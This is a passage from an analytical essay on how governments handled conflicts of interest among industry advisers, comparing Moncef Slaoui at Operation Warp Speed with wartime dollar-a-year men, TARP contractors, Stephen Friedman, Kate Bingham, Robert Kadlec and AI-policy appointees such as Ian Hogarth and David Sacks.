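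The HHS inspector general declined to rule on Slaoui's conflict. A separate audit by the inspector general, *ASPR Did Not Consistently Comply With Federal Requirements*, found fault with how the department's preparedness office (ASPR) had awarded research contracts. The audit followed an earlier investigation into ASPR's research funds, not the complaints about Slaoui, and it is not evidence that an adviser favored a company.

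Clyburn's Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis came closest to addressing whether the conflicts affected decisions. Its October 2020 interim report listed the advisers' holdings alongside the awards and described the conflicts as potential and apparently unresolved. It did not allege that any company had won an award because of them. The summary of the subcommittee's findings in *More Effective, More Efficient, More Equitable*, published the following year, omitted the advisers, though it included Emergent BioSolutions, a vaccine contractor whose manufacturing failures had ruined millions of doses.

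The subcommittee issued its final report in December 2022, after 24 transcribed interviews and a review of more than 950,000 documents, according to *House Coronavirus Subcommittee Issues and Discusses Final Report*, a summary by NACCHO, an association of local health departments. The subcommittee is not known to have found bias in the vaccine awards. The Democratic staff who wrote the report were highly critical of the Trump administration and had good reason to publicize any bias they found. The lack of such a finding counts somewhat in Slaoui's favor, but less than it would if the staff had obtained the selection records.

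### Vaccination surveys in 2020

An adviser's conflict of interest can do harm without changing any award if it makes people less willing to be vaccinated. Warren and colleagues told Azar in August 2020 that any loss of confidence in the program was "an immediate, grave threat to public health." In an October request for a review, Warren and Porter said the administration was already harming public trust (Office of Senator Warren, 2020).

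Willingness to be vaccinated fell that summer. The Pew Research Center asked adults whether they would definitely or probably get a vaccine if one were available that day, and Gallup asked whether they would agree to a free vaccine approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Survey dates in 2020 | Pollster | Willing to be vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April to 5 May | Pew | 72% |
| 8 to 13 September | Pew | 51% |
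| 14 to 27 September | Gallup | 50% |
| 16 to 29 November | Gallup | 63% |
| 18 to 29 November | Pew | 60% |

The decline coincided with the first letters and news reports about Slaoui's shares, but other things also happened between May and September. President Trump suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the November election. On the day Pew's September survey began, news broke that AstraZeneca had paused its trial over a possible side effect. In that survey, published as *U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), 78 percent said they worried more about approval moving too fast than too slowly. Speed and politics were much more prominent than the terms of Slaoui's contract, which most respondents had probably never heard of.

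The Pew surveys suggest that Slaoui's conflict was at most a small part of the decline. Willingness to be vaccinated fell by 21 points among both Democrats and Republicans, although the criticism came almost entirely from Democrats. Willingness then recovered during the weeks when his critics had the most to report. Clyburn's subcommittee published the advisers' holdings in late September and HHS released the contract on 30 October, yet the share of people with at least a fair amount of confidence in the development process rose from 65 percent in September to 75 percent in November. By then Pfizer and Moderna had announced strong trial results.

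This evidence does not rule out that the conflict reduced trust. Willingness might have recovered faster without it, or trust might have fallen mainly among a minority who were already suspicious of drug companies. Researchers could have isolated the effect by telling a random half of a sample about the adviser's shares and comparing the two groups' answers.

Kreps, Prasad, Brownstein and colleagues used a similar method to study other vaccine features in *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (2020). They showed nearly 2,000 adults descriptions of hypothetical vaccines, varying the features at random. An endorsement from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made people about 9 points more likely to choose a vaccine than one from Trump, while emergency authorization instead of full approval made them about 3 points less likely to do so.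 The researchers did not vary a government adviser's finances, and no experiment on Slaoui's case seems to exist.

The FDA, not Operation Warp Speed, decided whether a vaccine was safe and effective enough to use, so Slaoui's shares were more likely to lead to wasted money than to an unsafe vaccine. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, wrote that "there is a line separating" the government's funding from the agency's reviews, as reported in Axios' *House Democrats to investigate scientist leading "Operation Warp Speed"* (2020). The public may not have seen this distinction. In early September, KFF found that 62 percent of adults worried that political pressure would make the FDA rush its approval of a vaccine.

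### What experiments show about disclosure

Slaoui's critics wanted HHS to publish his holdings, but experiments suggest that disclosure alone is a poor remedy for a conflict and can make advice worse.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) reported the best-known result in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students guessed the value of coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could inspect the jars closely and send the guessers a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some of the guessers about this incentive.

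Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $20 when it was hidden from the guessers and about $24 when it was disclosed. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so they did worse and earned less than guessers who didn't know.

The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect recipients to discount their advice, or may feel free to give biased advice once recipients have had fair warning. The same three researchers found further support for both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

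Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had people choose between two prize draws while an adviser stood to gain if they picked the worse one. When the adviser disclosed this, people trusted the advice less but followed it more often. They seemed reluctant to imply that the adviser was dishonest, or to deny the adviser the reward. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

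In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who faced disclosure were more likely to turn the conflict down so that they could report having none. Disclosure may therefore work best before an appointment, when an expert can still sell the shares. HHS asked Slaoui for a statement of his holdings but did not plan to publish it, so disclosure gave him less incentive to sell.

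The experiments were small games, mostly with strangers and modest sums, and a cabinet secretary has more ways to check advice than a student in the coin experiment. Slaoui also had a reputation to protect. The experiments apply best to the officials around him, who knew about his GSK shares and worked with him every week. They might have found it awkward to discount a respected colleague's view of GSK, and would not have known how far to discount it. Publication was also useful to reporters and investigators, who were looking for conflicts rather than taking his advice, and the coin experiment did not test that use.

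Disclosing a conflict can also reduce trust in good work. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson, Myers and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials. The physicians were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had, even if the trial was rigorous. Published details of Slaoui's shares would probably have made some people distrust his advice too, however fair it was. HHS could have avoided both that distrust and the risks of secrecy only if he had sold the shares.

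### Whether Slaoui was indispensable

The best argument for the appointment is that, even granting all this, the alternative was worse. Few people had taken several vaccines from the laboratory to the market, the program needed someone with that experience immediately, and Slaoui would not serve if he had to sell his GSK shares. Warren and colleagues wrote that leaving his conflicts unresolved seemed to "serve no purpose other than enriching him personally." They overlooked the obvious purpose of recruiting him, although they mentioned his refusal in the same letter.

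The American death toll from COVID-19 rose from about 227,000 in late October 2020 to 449,000 in early February 2021, an average of more than 2,200 deaths a day. If Slaoui brought the vaccines forward by even a few days, he may have saved enough lives to outweigh one badly judged award.

But the argument holds only if no comparable expert would have accepted the ordinary rules, which HHS never established. A shortage of experts without financial interests does not prove this, since experts can sell their shares. It is unclear whether HHS offered the job to anyone else on the condition that they sell.

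Slaoui's refusal is good evidence about him, but it is not conclusive, because people often say they will not accept a condition when they think the other side may drop it. He sold his Moderna options and gave up several board seats, so he was willing to make some sacrifices for the job. If HHS had insisted on regular employment and offered to help him postpone the tax on a sale, he might still have said no, but HHS would then have learned something about how scarce such people were.

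HHS could have split the job instead of looking for an equally accomplished replacement for Slaoui. One person would have chosen among the vaccines, while Slaoui helped every company with trials and manufacturing. Hepburn, who led the vaccine work with Slaoui, was a Defense Department physician. A split would have made the program somewhat slower and less coherent, and might have been a mistake in May 2020. But the fair comparison is between Slaoui and the best arrangement available under the normal rules, and nobody outside the administration can tell how large that difference was.

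David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, took over the program's scientific leadership in January 2021. By then, officials had chosen the six candidates and two were already in use, so his appointment shows that the program could continue without Slaoui but not that it could have started equally well without him.

Slaoui thought the scrutiny itself was a danger. On a July 2020 podcast, he complained that it distracted his teams, said he was "resentful" of the questions about his finances, and called them wrong and unethical. Warren and colleagues replied that his comments were "utterly mystifying." They wrote that he was unfit for a senior role in the search for a vaccine if he could not answer basic questions about his finances without undermining that search.

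That reply was too harsh, since a capable scientist can resent an inquiry and still do the job well. But Slaoui gave no example of a trial or shipment that the questions had delayed, and two vaccines received authorization within five months of the podcast. Scrutiny might have helped the program. Clyburn and his Democratic colleagues argued in December that Congress might have learned earlier of a possible shortage of Pfizer doses if GAO had received the vaccine contracts promptly.

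## Other emergency programs led by industry figures

HHS argued that it could not recruit an expert of Slaoui's standing on the usual terms. Other emergency programs had the same difficulty recruiting experts and dealt with it differently. During the Second World War, American agencies took on executives whose companies still paid them. In 2008 the Treasury hired financial firms to help rescue the banks, while the chairman of the New York Federal Reserve sat on the board of a bank it supervised. In 2020 Britain put a venture capitalist in charge of choosing COVID-19 vaccines, and the American official responsible for emergency medical supplies had once consulted for one of his main suppliers. These cases can be compared on the person's legal status, authority, disclosures and holdings, and on the outside checks on the program.

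### Executives on company pay

The War Production Board, which President Roosevelt created in January 1942, told American factories when to stop making civilian goods and start making weapons. Many of its senior staff came from the industries it controlled. Their companies kept paying their salaries, and the government paid them a dollar a year because the law generally barred it from accepting free labor. These "dollar-a-year men" had a closer tie to industry than Slaoui, who had retired from GSK three years before he joined Operation Warp Speed.

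Time's *U.S. At War* reported that Robert Guthrie resigned from the board early in 1942, saying that its dollar-a-year men were generally slowing the war effort. The Senate Special Committee (1942), which Harry Truman chaired, devoted a report to Guthrie's charges, particularly as they affected makers of durable consumer goods. A refrigerator company that converted to weapons early might lose customers to one that waited, and an official who expected to return to the business might sympathize with companies that delayed. But shortages of machine tools and materials also slowed factories, so a late conversion did not prove that an official was biased.

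*Time* introduced the story with a remark from the London *Economist* about British businessmen in government. The *Economist* suggested that someone who had spent a lifetime in a trade might "see the pain more clearly than the necessity." Selling shares or giving up a company salary would not have solved that problem.

Donald Nelson, the board's chairman and a former Sears executive, defended the arrangement in public. Time reported that he called these men's talents essential, and noted that they took the government's dollar while "still drawing industry's thousands." HHS later made a similar argument about Slaoui. Nelson could manage the conflicts more easily, though, because he had many executives and could in principle keep each one away from decisions about his own company. Truman disliked the practice but let Nelson continue it because he thought whoever ran war production should choose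 his own staff.

Truman's committee could not dismiss anyone, but it could hold hearings and publish reports while the program was still running. It also heard from factory workers. According to a U.S. Senate history, employees at one engine plant described how managers deliberately misplaced the paperwork on bad parts so they could ship them. Some army officials called such reports to elected officials "insubordination," and some members of the administration wanted the committee to stop once the country was at war. Slaoui made a similar complaint about scrutiny in 2020. The wartime committee continued its work, with little sign that production suffered.

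Congress returned to the subject in 1950, during the Korean War, with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry in an emergency. The act allows the president to employ people "of outstanding experience and ability without compensation." But under the policies in the U.S. Code, full-time, salaried employees should do the work as far as possible, and unpaid appointees should normally only advise. An agency may give an unpaid appointee another kind of job only if the job needs exceptional ability that the agency cannot get from a salaried employee. The agency must announce each appointment and name the appointee's private employer. Appointees who do not file a public financial report must file a confidential one.

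These terms would have addressed several of the complaints about Slaoui. They allow an exception for scarce expertise without classifying the expert as a contractor, and the public is told where the expert came from. One weakness they share with his contract is the assumption that giving advice is safe.

Until 2009 the act also required agencies to avoid conflicts between these appointees' duties and their private interests "to as great an extent as possible." Congress then removed that sentence, according to an amendment history from CustomsMobile. Congress may have thought it redundant because the general ethics laws already covered unpaid employees.

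### Contractors in the bank rescue

The response to the 2008 financial crisis is the best evidence that contractors can work under strict conflict rules. On 3 October 2008, Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion to stabilize the financial system. The Treasury did not have enough people who could value and manage mortgage investments, so it hired outside firms, some of them as "financial agents," which act on the government's behalf. By June 2012, the Treasury had committed more than $900 million to contracts and agency agreements, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

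The conflict-of-interest laws for government employees did not apply to Slaoui, and GAO pointed out that they did not apply to the people who worked for these firms either. But the firms that best understood troubled assets often owned some, or managed them for clients, and could profit from knowing what the government would buy and at what price.

The Treasury issued interim guidelines on 6 October, three days after the program became law. It turned them into a binding interim rule in January 2009 and completed the final version, *TARP Conflicts of Interest* (2011), almost three years after the crisis began. The rule dealt with firms and their staff separately.

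For a firm, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set out three main steps:

1. Before hiring the firm, the Treasury had to conclude that no conflict remained without adequate safeguards, or expressly waive it.
2. Once the Treasury approved a plan for managing a conflict, the plan became an enforceable part of the agreement.
3. The firm had to keep looking for new conflicts, and report any within five business days of learning of them.

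The firm also had to collect information about key individuals' finances. For work on troubled assets, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required this information to be at least as extensive as what certain new federal employees give on Form 450. A person with a conflict could do the work only if the program's chief compliance officer either was satisfied that the safeguards had "neutralized the conflict" or granted a waiver.

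HHS could have written similar terms into ADV's contract. HHS's form left ADV to decide which of Slaoui's board seats mattered, whereas the Treasury gave the final decision on conflicts to a named official. But Treasury officials could waive a conflict or, in urgent circumstances, allow more time for disclosure. The firms reported to the Treasury, so the public still had to trust the department's judgment.

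Congress set up several outside checks on that judgment. The 2008 law created an oversight board, a congressional panel and a special inspector general for the program, and directed GAO to audit it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*. The oversight board was the least independent of these because the treasury secretary was a member. GAO had to report at least every 60 days.

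After TARP's first year, GAO found that the Treasury had taken important steps on conflicts of interest among its 52 contractors and agents. According to *GAO gives Treasury its one year TARP checkup*, a summary by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), these included a database of questions and waiver requests, and guidelines for documenting conflicts. POGO remained worried about asset managers with a financial interest in the services they were providing. GAO's findings show that the Treasury had a real process for handling conflicts, though not that every firm gave disinterested advice. An investigator who suspected bias would have had records to start from.

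### The New York Fed chairman's Goldman Sachs shares

The Federal Reserve had a stricter rule for some of its directors but applied it less well. Stephen Friedman chaired the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the Fed's twelve regional banks. He was also a director and former head of Goldman Sachs and owned about 46,000 of its shares, according to a letter from the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee (2010).

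Friedman's ties to Goldman were permissible while it was an investment bank. In September 2008, to get access to emergency lending, Goldman became a bank holding company, which put it under the New York Fed's supervision. Friedman held a seat that the Federal Reserve System reserves for people from outside banking, and its rules barred him from being a director or shareholder of a bank holding company. The change in Goldman's status, which he had not made as the New York Fed's chairman, immediately gave him a conflict of interest.

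Officials at the New York Fed asked for a waiver in October. According to Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, they did not announce the request publicly or consult their full board. The Federal Reserve granted the waiver in January 2009. The International Business Times reported in *NY Fed chair resigns amid stock purchase questions* that Friedman bought more Goldman shares in December 2008 and again in January. *The Sanders Report on the GAO Audit on Major Conflicts of Interest* (Sanders, 2011) dates the waiver to late 2008, but if the January date is right, Friedman made the December purchase while still waiting for permission to keep the shares he had.

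The *Wall Street Journal* reported the purchases on Monday, 4 May 2009, and Friedman resigned that Thursday. *Stephen Friedman relinquishes post at New York Fed* quotes his resignation letter, in which he wrote that he had stayed "to provide continuity during a time of financial market instability" and had complied with the rules. Continuity was a fair reason to keep him for a few weeks, but he did not need to buy more shares to provide it. A waiver could have forbidden him from buying more without hindering the emergency response.

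His influence is harder to assess. Directors of a regional Fed bank do not supervise individual banks day to day, but they help choose the Fed bank's president, who oversees the staff who do. Section 208 covers these directors, so he could not lawfully have taken part in a decision about Goldman without permission. There is no public evidence that he did. But according to Better Markets, GAO later found that most regional Fed banks' bylaws did not document the board's role in supervision. This made it difficult for outsiders to tell how far a director's influence extended.

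Friedman's case was not isolated. According to POGO's *GAO Raises Serious Concerns about Conflicts of Interest and Inadequate Transparency*, GAO identified at least 18 current and former directors with ties to institutions that had used the Fed's emergency programs. It recommended that the Fed adopt a formal process for waivers and publish those it granted.

The New York Fed also gave a waiver to William Dudley, a senior official who became its president in January 2009. The waiver let him work on the rescue of the insurer AIG while he owned AIG shares, according to *Audit Reveals Geithner Gave Top Official Waiver to Hold AIG Shares* (Hughes and Derby, 2011). He had sold the shares by the time the audit appeared in 2011. Selling during a rescue can also be a problem, however, because an official who already knows the government's plans could be trading on inside information. Divestiture is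 therefore much easier before an official starts work, and Slaoui's sale of his Moderna shares came close to that timing.

### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

The British health secretary asked Kate Bingham to chair the government's Vaccine Taskforce on 5 May 2020. Bingham was a managing partner at SV Health Investors, a venture capital firm that builds and funds biotechnology companies. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that there had been no formal open selection and that she believed Prime Minister Boris Johnson had largely made the decision. She had been at university with Johnson, and her husband was a Treasury minister. She agreed to serve for six months, with a direct line to Johnson.

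She had broad authority but could not spend money. She set the taskforce's strategy, reported to the prime minister and was not accountable to either of the departments involved, according to *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending watchdog. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in oral evidence that her group "made recommendations." Civil servants handled the contracts. Proposals above £150 million went to an investment committee in the business department and then to a panel of four ministers.

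That panel had approved every vaccine contract by 8 December 2020. As with the board that oversaw Slaoui, it is hard to tell from approvals alone how closely the ministers examined the advice. But Britain kept one safeguard that would have left a record. Each proposal still needed a full business case and an assessment by the department's accounting officer, a senior civil servant who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending.

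Bingham described the vetting of her own interests as "thorough and impressive." A health department official examined her companies and SV's funds, and the Cabinet Office approved the result. She completed a detailed declaration of interests for the business department, updated it during her term, and left several boards and committees. SV agreed that none of its funds would invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies while she served.

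The firm also managed a publicly listed trust that invested in biotechnology shares. It stopped the trust from buying or selling vaccine shares during 2020 and for 12 months after Bingham left her government job. She said this was potentially costly for the trust's investors, because vaccine companies made up a significant part of the market index and the trust could not adjust its holdings to match. The restriction continued after she left, which is an advantage over Slaoui's donation clause, which measured his gains only until he left.

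A trading freeze prevents people from using inside information, but unlike a sale, it does not remove the conflict, because any vaccine shares the trust already owned could still rise or fall with the government's decisions. Bingham also remained a partner at SV. Critics pointed to Alchemab, an antibody company in which one of the firm's funds had invested. The business department replied that she had resigned from Alchemab, stepped away from her role at SV, and no longer had "knowledge of or influence on" the company's operations, as Goodwin reported for the London Economic. The department did not say whether she could gain if the investment did well. The White House had also not addressed financial gain when it defended Slaoui's affiliations.

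Other people around the taskforce had ties to industry as well:

- **Clive Dix**, her deputy, ran the team that recommended which vaccines to buy. He had been executive chairman of C4X Discovery, a drug research company, since 2010, and told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he still held the post.
- **Steve Bates**, a member of the steering group, was chief executive of the BioIndustry Association, a trade body. His position was the closest British equivalent to that of the dollar-a-year men.
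- **Patrick Vallance**, the government's chief scientific adviser, had established the taskforce and chaired its expert advisory board. He had previously led research at GSK and still owned shares in it.

Vallance is a useful comparison to Slaoui because he held shares in the same company and the British government was also ordering its vaccine. His shares came from a deferred bonus, and a mandatory holding period barred him from selling them until March 2021, according to a UK government register of interests. The obvious remedy was therefore to keep him out of purchasing decisions. The public learned of the shares in September 2020. The government later published the interests of its emergency science advisers after calls for more transparency, Research Professional News reported.

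By December 2020, 38 people in the taskforce had registered at least one conflict of interest. The taskforce then had the equivalent of about 202 full-time staff, including about 80 from outside the civil service. The count of 38 could mean that many of the taskforce's experts had a stake in the outcome, or that officials asked careful questions and people answered them. Bingham's evidence supports the second explanation. She said that everyone went through the same review as she did and that nobody was involved with a COVID-19 vaccine company. The business department told the National Audit Office that its personnel staff and the taskforce's management office shared the register every week. The auditors did not say whether anyone on the register had stayed out of a decision.

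They were more critical of how officials compared vaccines. The taskforce started with about 190 candidates, cut them to 23 and began detailed checks on 12. It did not use a common numerical scoring system, which made it harder to see how it had chosen each vaccine. Officials explained that information arrived at different times and that they could not compare different types of vaccine side by side. Their explanation is believable, but rough scores with written reasons would have helped anyone later checking a recommendation for bias.

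The British appointment still weakens HHS's claim about scarcity. Bingham accepted limits on her firm's investments, and Hallett counted vaccines among the pandemic's "success stories" in *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, issued for the inquiry in April 2026. Britain's success shows that careful vetting need not ruin an emergency program, although success does not prove that the advice was unbiased, in Britain or in the United States. However, Bingham had less to give up than Slaoui. She said she had never invested venture capital in preventive vaccines. She knew how to judge young drug companies but had not spent her career at one of the main bidders, and Britain hired vaccine specialists to work under her.

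### A former client at the national stockpile

Robert Kadlec was a federal employee, the status that Slaoui's critics wanted for Slaoui. President Trump nominated him in 2017 as HHS's assistant secretary for preparedness and response, and the Senate confirmed him. He was subject to Section 208 and had to file a public financial report.

Kadlec's conflict of interest came from earlier work. Until 2015 he had been a consultant to Emergent BioSolutions, which sells vaccines to the government's emergency stockpile, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021). The subcommittee later put his fees from the company at $360,000 or more. In 2012 he had co-founded a biodefense company, East West Protection, with Emergent's founder, Fuad El-Hibri, and he sold El-Hibri his share in January 2015. Kadlec listed neither connection on his forms for the Senate health committee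 or the Office of Government Ethics, according to the Office of Senator Baldwin (2020).

Section 208 did not cover these ties once they had ended. Under a separate ethics rule, federal employees are supposed to consider stepping back from matters involving anyone they consulted for, normally only within the previous year. Trump's 2017 ethics pledge covered clients from the previous two years. Kadlec took office in August 2017, so the first limit had expired and the second probably had too. The main remaining control was disclosure. Nominees have to report positions from the two previous calendar years, and based on the dates in Baldwin's letter, Kadlec's post at East West seems to have fallen just inside that period.

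Roll Call's *Trump health officials approach to contracts faces scrutiny* (2020) reports that after Kadlec took office, his department agreed to buy up to $2.8 billion of smallpox vaccine from Emergent over ten years. The price rose from $4.27 a dose to $9.44. Talking Points Memo's *Government Stockpile Secretary Under Scrutiny For Business Ties To Pharma* reports that Emergent had acquired the vaccine from its previous owner four days after Kadlec's nomination. The timing is probably a coincidence, because companies usually take months to negotiate such a purchase. Emergent was also the only licensed maker, which would explain the lack of competitive bidding. But negotiating with a single supplier depends heavily on the official's willingness to resist a high price, so a former consultant to that supplier is a poor choice for the job.

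Emergent then received a $628 million contract to make COVID-19 vaccines for other companies. By the time its executives appeared before the House in May 2021, regulators had not found any doses usable, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Contamination had affected up to 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

The government might well have chosen Emergent even without Kadlec. Years before he took office, it had contracted with the company to prepare a factory for a flu pandemic, and few other companies had capacity ready. Emergent's chief executive, Robert Kramer, testified that he was not aware of Kadlec being directly involved in awarding the COVID-19 vaccine contract, according to ABC News. But a House memo said that Kadlec had personally vouched for Emergent and asked in August 2020 that its contract receive a "priority rating," which puts a supplier's orders ahead of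 others. The Office of Senator Warren (2025) wrote that he did so despite repeated findings of serious quality problems at Emergent's factories.

If that account is right, his old tie may have affected how he supervised Emergent more than why the government hired it. A past relationship can make an official slow to believe bad news about a supplier. Employee status did little to prevent this, because the rules for employees mainly cover current interests and short periods after a job ends. Disclosure could have helped, because senators who knew about the consulting fees in 2017 could have asked him, as a condition of confirmation, to leave Emergent's contracts to someone else.

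### What the need for speed explains

Urgency explains fewer of the missing controls than officials tended to suggest. The Treasury wrote conflict guidelines in three days. Britain vetted Bingham and announced her appointment within 11 days of the first call. HHS had nine days between Azar's offer to Slaoui and Trump's announcement, enough time for a similar review, though perhaps not for a full federal appointment. The Federal Reserve took three months to decide on Friedman's waiver, and the delay did not help the emergency response.

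To move quickly, Britain appointed the taskforce's chair without an open competition, which might have taken months, and left it partly unclear who was in charge. The senior official responsible for the taskforce's performance started in June 2020, but the government did not settle the details of that role until November. The government handled spending reviews more sensibly. The investment committee still considered each large proposal, but took seven to nine days instead of four weeks.

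How well a conflict was controlled depended little on the person's legal status. The Treasury's contractors faced more detailed conditions than the dollar-a-year men, who were federal appointees, and Kadlec's Senate confirmation did not reveal his former clients. The timing of outside checks mattered more. Truman's committee and GAO's bank-rescue auditors reported while officials could still change course, and Britain's auditors published their first review eight days after vaccinations began. By contrast, GAO's report on the Fed's directors appeared in 2011, and the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) interviewed Kadlec more than a year after he had left HHS.

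The table compares these cases with Slaoui's.

| Case | Legal status | Authority | Disclosure | Treatment of holdings | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar-a-year men, 1940s | Federal appointees on company pay | Helped run war production | No public financial report, since that system dates from 1978 | Kept their company salaries | Truman's committee, during the program |
| Bank-rescue firms, from 2008 | Contractors and financial agents | Valued and managed assets for the Treasury | To the Treasury, with key staff on troubled assets reporting at least as much as on Form 450 | Safeguards, removal from the work, or a waiver | Special inspector general, congressional panel, and GAO at least every 60 days |
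| Stephen Friedman, 2008–09 | Regional Fed director, covered by Section 208 | Chaired the board, without day-to-day supervision of banks | Fed officials knew, but did not announce the waiver request | Kept his Goldman shares and bought more | The press in 2009, GAO in 2011 |
| Kate Bingham, 2020 | Temporary government appointee | Set strategy and recommended vaccines, which ministers approved | Detailed declaration to officials, with updates | Left boards, stayed a partner at SV, which paused vaccine trades | National Audit Office and Parliament within months, public inquiry later |
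| Robert Kadlec, 2017–21 | Senate-confirmed employee | Led the office that awarded the contracts | Public report and Senate form, both without his Emergent ties | Sold his East West stake before taking office | Press and Congress, mostly after the awards |
| Moncef Slaoui, 2020–21 | Contractor through ADV | Recommended vaccines, which a board approved | Private statement to HHS, which a House subcommittee later disclosed | Sold Moderna, kept GSK with a promise to donate some gains | House subcommittee, with little help from the inspectors general |

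## Industry figures in government AI posts

In June 2023 the British government tried to repeat the success of its Vaccine Taskforce with a similar group for artificial intelligence, and again it chose an investor as chairman. Since then, several people with ties to the AI industry have taken government posts in Britain and the United States. These have mostly been ordinary policy jobs, and none came with the power to spend money on the scale of Operation Warp Speed or to order a company to shut down a dangerous system. But an adviser on AI policy can affect the value of the whole industry, so governments have still had to decide which financial interests these appointees may keep.

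### Ian Hogarth and Britain's AI taskforce

The chairman, Ian Hogarth, was a technology entrepreneur who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models). In a *Financial Times* essay that April, he had called for a slower race toward "God-like AI" and mentioned his investments. His taskforce started with £100 million to study the most advanced models and their risks.

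The government said Hogarth had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built such models or tools for making them safe. This removed the most serious conflict, because his taskforce would examine those companies. The agreement seems to have let him keep shares in companies that only used AI, although government policy could affect them too.

Selling could have been very expensive for Hogarth. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in 2023 and at hundreds of billions three years later. He accepted the condition, which is some evidence that a government can insist on a sale and still recruit someone who knows the industry. But he cared enough about the subject to have written about it at length, and other investors might have refused. The taskforce became a permanent institute that tests models but does not license them, so its chairman had less direct power over companies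 than an adviser who helps decide which of them to pay.

### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. Shyam Sankar was chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the military, and Andrew Bosworth held the same job at Meta. Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, was advising the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They kept their civilian jobs, and the Army expected each to work about 120 hours a year.

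The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the four would stay off projects that could benefit them or their companies, and would not share information with their employers. Such recusal is easier for someone who advises the Army on recruiting or training for three weeks a year than it would have been for Slaoui. The law also supports it, because Title 18 classes Reserve officers as special government employees while they are on active duty solely for training, which makes them subject to Section 208 during that time. Section 208 treats an employer's financial interests like the officer's own.

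Within a week of the ceremony, the Defense Department gave OpenAI, one of the employers, a contract worth up to $200 million. That summer, the Army agreed terms under which it could buy up to $10 billion of software and services over ten years from Palantir, another of the employers. Such deals usually take months to negotiate, and there is no public evidence that any of the four influenced them.

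Supporters could point out that the military has long commissioned doctors and lawyers directly, and that it badly needs people who understand modern software. But a surgeon's hospital rarely bids for Army contracts. An executive who stays out of every purchasing decision may still learn which problems worry the generals most, and is unlikely to forget them after returning to work. The Army permitted the conflict and relied on recusal to manage it, but outsiders cannot easily check who left which meetings.

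### David Sacks's sales and working days

David Sacks had much more influence over AI policy than the reservists. He co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and became President Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto in January 2025. He served as a special government employee, the status that Warren and colleagues had wanted for Slaoui, and remained at Craft.

Sacks began by selling crypto holdings. Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported that he and Craft had sold more than $200 million worth, of which at least $85 million was his own. That is several times what Slaoui received for his Moderna options. Special government employees cannot postpone the tax on such sales, so Sacks may have paid more to comply than a regular employee would have.

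Private companies may also pay special government employees like Sacks for the time they spend on government work, as Senator Warren's office (2025) pointed out in a September letter. Craft could therefore lawfully have kept paying him, much as manufacturers paid the dollar-a-year men. Warren's office argued that Congress allows this flexibility because such employees are supposed to work no more than 130 days a year.

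By then about 165 working days had passed since Sacks started. To stay within the limit, he would have had to do no government work on about one in five of them. Particle News reported in March 2026 that he had finished a 130-day stint. If that was his total, he worked for the government on fewer than half of the working days in his 14 months as special adviser. A part-time adviser could do that, but someone so prominent would have needed to keep careful records, and it is unclear how the White House counted his days.

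### What his waivers allowed

Sacks needed waivers for the holdings he and Craft had not sold. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) describes two of them, an 11-page waiver on crypto from March 2025 and one on AI from June.

The White House counsel, David Warrington, signed the first waiver. The Lever, an investigative news site, called it a "blanket" waiver, but the passage it quoted covered only "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry," meaning policies that affect the industry as a whole. Under that wording, Sacks could help write a bill on digital currencies that would raise or lower the value of many companies at once, but he could not advise on a contract or license for one company in which he had a stake. Slaoui's conflict involved specific companies, because he was comparing their vaccines.

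For an adviser on industry policy, though, permission to work on general matters covers most of the job. Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University who specializes in government ethics, read the crypto waiver and told Loizos, "This is graft." She accused the White House lawyer who wrote it of doing Trump's bidding. The waiver alone can't prove her accusation, since Section 208 allows waivers and presidents of both parties have used them.

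Unlike HHS in Slaoui's case, the White House also had a named official set out reasons in writing, and the public could read them. But a waiver depends on facts about the person's wealth. In a 2025 letter to the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), published by the Senate Banking Committee, critics complained that Sacks's financial report was not public, so nobody outside could verify the facts in the waiver. The timing made this worse, because Trump had fired OGE's Senate-confirmed director a month before Warrington signed the waiver, as The Lever noted.

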